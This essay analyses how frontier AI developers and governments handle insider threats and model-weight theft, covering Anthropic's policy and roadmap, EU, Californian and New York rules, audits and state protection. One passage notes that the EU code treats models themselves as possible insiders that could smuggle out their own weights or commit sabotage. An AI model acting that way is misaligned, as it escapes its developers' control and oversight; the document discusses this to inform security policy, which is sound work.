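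The two columns differ widely in the last row. Anthropic plans to watch its insiders, but recommends that the industry restrict them so tightly that nobody could cause a catastrophe. It says it can't promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It commits to delaying a model of this kind in two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors already have strong protections, it will match them. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

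In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the new version of its policy: tests couldn't show clearly whether models had crossed the old thresholds, governments had been slow to act, and the higher levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example of the last, it cites RAND's judgement that SL5 would probably need help from national security agencies. The policy adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

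For theft, this reasoning has some force. Suppose five companies have models of similar ability. Four each have a 1% chance of losing theirs to a thief in a given year, and the fifth has a 20% chance. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is about 23% (1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8). If the first four companies reduced their risk to zero, the overall chance would fall only to 20%. If the fifth reduced its risk to 1%, the overall chance would fall to about 5%. Improving the worst company's security therefore helps much more than perfecting the security of the best.

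But the example also assumes that the stolen models are interchangeable. When one company is clearly ahead, its weights are the ones worth stealing, and its security matters most. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to delay when it has a significant lead, but it judges for itself whether it has one. Mowshowitz objects to the policy's reliance on such judgements. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as good, which he says leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. That goes a little too far, because the policy still firmly commits Anthropic to publishing and seeking review. But he is right that an outsider can no longer point to a level of security and say that Anthropic must stop until it gets there.

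### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic now keeps most of its specific security plans in a separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic (2026) calls these plans public goals, not commitments, and records in the roadmap whether it has met them. As of 19 October 2026, two of the goals matter most for insider threats. By January 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by people and models. By July 2027, it wants to have made "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, but the public can't check whether it has done so without seeing the full list, which isn't public.

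The roadmap does let outsiders see plans change. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of a research project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the same people to work on more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they slowed work down, and planned to run some models in such environments soon. It judged the goal "broadly achieved", which is generous given that it had not concentrated on physical security to match.

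A second prototype checks that the answers leaving Anthropic's servers come from a specific set of weights. It works on the live service, so this kind of checking is no longer limited to research experiments on smaller models. While building it, the company began signing its internal traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic thinks its models might automate AI research as soon as early 2027. Its own recommendations would then call for security around SL4, months before the July deadline for its general improvements.

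Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees but hides parts of it from the public to avoid informing attackers. This does not protect against insiders, since any employee who turned malicious would already have read the hidden parts. But employees are also best placed to notice when the company falls short. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with its risk reports. In July 2026 it stopped promising full versions to all staff with ordinary clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The change protects secrets better, but it leaves fewer employees able to read the full reports and object.

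### What the law requires

#### Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't mention insiders or define "adequate". A code of practice adds some detail. Companies that sign it must name the types of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders. The code's appendix, which Delaney and colleagues quote, also treats models as possible insiders, so signatories must guard against a model that smuggles out its own weights or commits sabotage.

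Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a description of all the security measures they have implemented, which is far more than the public gets.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and that month it sent requests for information about security practices. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company is accused of anything. A written answer can't prove that a barrier works, but a company that gives a false or incomplete one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No developer's voluntary framework has a comparable penalty for an untrue statement. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts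 to do so.

#### American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Large developers must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

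The law has two gaps that matter for theft. First, Delaney and colleagues point out that it sets no minimum standard for the company's plan, so a developer that promises little can easily comply. This gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Second, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Companies must report such incidents within 15 days, but a company whose best model was stolen by a spy might have no duty under this provision to tell the state unless the theft led to physical harm.

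New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules for frameworks are nearly the same as California's, so they cover insiders in the same way. It gives oversight to an office in the state's financial regulator, which has long examined banks. Neither New York nor California requires an outside auditor to check a developer's security, but Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028.

#### The White House accord

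On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these terms is specific to insiders, though the internal controls would presumably apply to them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though according to NDTV Profit, Trump described it as morally binding.

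The accord includes Meta, which refused to sign the European code, and it provides for an outside auditor, which California's law doesn't. But a company can dismiss a critical auditor or leave the accord without breaking any law. The accord could still be useful if the companies publish their auditors' findings, because investors and customers would then notice if a company stopped publishing them.

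### What an audit can establish

Some of the things an auditor can check reveal very little about security. Anthropic promises in its policy a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every risk report on time without learning whether an engineer could steal the model weights.

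Anthropic sets a higher standard for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They see everything the company can legally show them and publish their opinion of its reasoning and redactions. The company has to arrange such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. It says its earlier models didn't require one, although it was running trials. The board's independent trust, which Anthropic created to guard its public mission, can also request a review at any time.

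Even an auditor with full access usually examines only a sample. Suppose a company granted 500 exceptions to its two-person rule last year and five were improper. An auditor who examines 50 at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to examine about 225. These figures assume a random sample, so they don't apply if the company chooses which records to show.

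A realistic attack, in which an outside team with employee credentials tries to steal the weights, would reveal more than records do. The company can't dispute a successful theft, though a failed attempt may only mean that the team lacked time or skill. The company can publish the outcome and the date of the repairs without revealing the method. OpenAI's framework lists regular third-party audits among its security controls, but an audit can be anything from a document review to an attack of this kind.

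Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a longer period, could see how staff behave when no inspection is due. Anthropic has committed to having them and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them, including who pays. Who pays matters because an evaluator whose income depends on one company's invitation has a reason not to offend it.

### Reporting insider risk to regulators

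Companies use their most powerful models internally before anyone outside can test them. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic had Mythos Preview in use for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal versions sometimes lack the usual safety filters, so an insider can misuse a model without stealing it. They propose that developers report this danger to regulators under three headings:

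- **Means.** How much more could an employee do with the internal model than with a public one? Evidence includes controlled experiments and tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- **Motive.** How does the company vet people in sensitive jobs, how many has it flagged, and how often do staff break security rules?
- **Opportunity.** Who can query the model, retrain it or copy its weights, and who can use versions with reduced filters? The count would include the weights of retired models that are still dangerous.

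Regulators would get an update every three months, and within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined the company's earlier case for safety. The company would have to present the best counterarguments to its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out. All the material on insiders would go into a confidential annex.

The evidence on motive is the weakest part of the proposal. Delaney and colleagues would count a low number of flagged employees in the company's favour, but a company can flag nobody by never looking for malicious insiders, and a sensitive detector may flag dozens of honest people. The number is informative only alongside the detector's error rates, which the company could estimate with planted tests. Counts of people with access are more useful because a regulator can compare them between companies and over time without guessing anyone's intentions.

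Another proposal is to judge an internal model by how much risk it adds to what public models already make possible. This avoids blaming a company for dangers that exist anyway, but each time a developer releases a more dangerous public model, its next internal model looks safer by comparison. A regulator would therefore need to track the total risk as well.

A confidential annex would be a target for theft because it would list the weak points of several leading companies in one place. Governments have lost sensitive files before, as in the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management. The regulator could leave the most detailed parts at the companies and send inspectors to read them there. It would also need staff who understand them. Delaney and colleagues concede that reports are of little use if regulators can't assess them.

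### The case for state protection

Laws and audits can make companies keep their promises, but Anthropic and xAI don't promise to stop a foreign intelligence service. Google's framework calls for such protection only at its highest threshold. Some people therefore argue that governments should help protect the best models or take over their protection. They reason that foreign states will try to steal these models, and that governments can stop them but companies alone can't.

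#### Will states try?

Gekker and colleagues cite the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment, which identifies AI as a priority target for foreign services. The experts they consulted also reported that states were targeting American AI companies. Much of the other evidence is secret. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and benefits if people take the threat seriously.

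The public cases are less conclusive than the warnings. A judge found no proof that Linwei Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, and prosecutors in the OpenAI case conceded they knew of no evidence of espionage. A state may also have easier options, such as distilling a model through its answers or waiting for someone to release a similar model openly.

Still, the argument depends only on a state having tried to steal a model, and it would be surprising if none had, because an attempt is cheap for a state. RAND's fourth class of attacker spends up to $10 million on an operation. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so a one-in-five chance of obtaining it would be worth about $16 million if the model is valued at its training cost. Later models are more expensive.

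#### Can companies stop them alone?

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and Gekker and colleagues write that states pose threats beyond what any single company can handle. Some of the reasons are unlikely to change. A company can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, impose sanctions or protect an employee's parents abroad.

Other reasons have more to do with money and priorities. The non-profit task force behind the SL5 draft thinks developers could reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic chose to postpone its work on extreme security and use the staff elsewhere, which may have been sensible. A company that says only the state can stop spies also has an excuse for promising less, and may get public money for security measures it could afford itself. A company needs no government help to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, and doing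 so hinders spies as well as thieves working alone.

The premise is therefore true of intelligence gathering and deterrence. It's much less convincing for access rules, logs and locked rooms.

#### Would governments do better?

Governments have more experience with spies, but their own insiders have done enormous damage. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied much of the agency's collection of hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published the following year. An internal task force found in 2017 that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the agency hadn't kept its most sensitive tools separate from one another, and that it had no effective controls on removable storage. The task force couldn't determine exactly how much he had taken, and said the agency might never have known of the theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the tools.

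This case resembles the one that worries AI companies. The thief stole software he had helped write, and the people who built the tools had cared more about building them than protecting them. He had a security clearance. So did Edward Snowden, a contractor who had taken a vast number of documents from the National Security Agency three years earlier, and Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard who turned out in 2023 to have been posting classified documents to an online chat group.

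These examples don't show that governments are worse than companies at keeping secrets. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, so even a very low rate of betrayal produces some spectacular cases, and there is no public list of the secrets that were kept. Governments also run isolated networks on a scale that AI companies are only starting to try. But a government office would still face insider threats, and transferring model weights to one would add a new group of people who could steal them.

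Only a state can provide deterrence. It came first for importance among Gekker and colleagues' priorities, though it isn't among their ten most cost-effective. They propose a detailed, mostly classified policy on how the United States would respond to theft, sabotage or the coercion of AI staff, and a shorter public warning that leaves some doubt about the exact response. The public warning would have to be credible even when the government couldn't reveal how it knew who was responsible. They acknowledge that it might backfire by advertising how valuable and vulnerable the models are. An overly rigid threat could also force a dangerous confrontation over a theft that turned out to be the work of one engineer acting out of greed.

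#### Assistance or takeover

Even if all three premises were true, they would be a better argument for government help than for a takeover. Without being given a copy of the weights, an intelligence agency can warn a company about a recruiter or test its defences with a realistic attack, and a government can pay for research into secure chips that no company would fund alone.

A government takeover would concentrate power. If advanced models can do the work of large research teams, as Anthropic expects, whoever controls them could develop weapons or run mass surveillance with very few people. Officials who might have refused an unlawful order would no longer be needed. The secrecy that kept out foreign spies would also keep out journalists, courts and independent researchers, and the government could hardly audit its own project impartially. Anthropic's recommendation that controls should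 hold against a company's chief executive would also have to apply to a president.

Supporters of a government takeover can answer that unelected chief executives are already powerful, whereas a government answers to voters and judges. This is a serious reply, but it depends on voters and judges being able to find out what the government is doing, which classification makes difficult. The project could also lose many of its researchers in a takeover, since officials have already considered barring foreign nationals from work on the most advanced models.

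Help from an agency also carries risks. An agency that vets a company's staff could use the process to exclude its critics, and a company that relies on an agency's warnings may hesitate to challenge it on other matters. A law could limit these risks by stating what help an agency may give and what data it may keep, and by creating an independent body to hear appeals from employees who lose their access. The company would still hold the weights and be responsible for securing them, and the regulator that audits the company should be separate from the agency that helps it.
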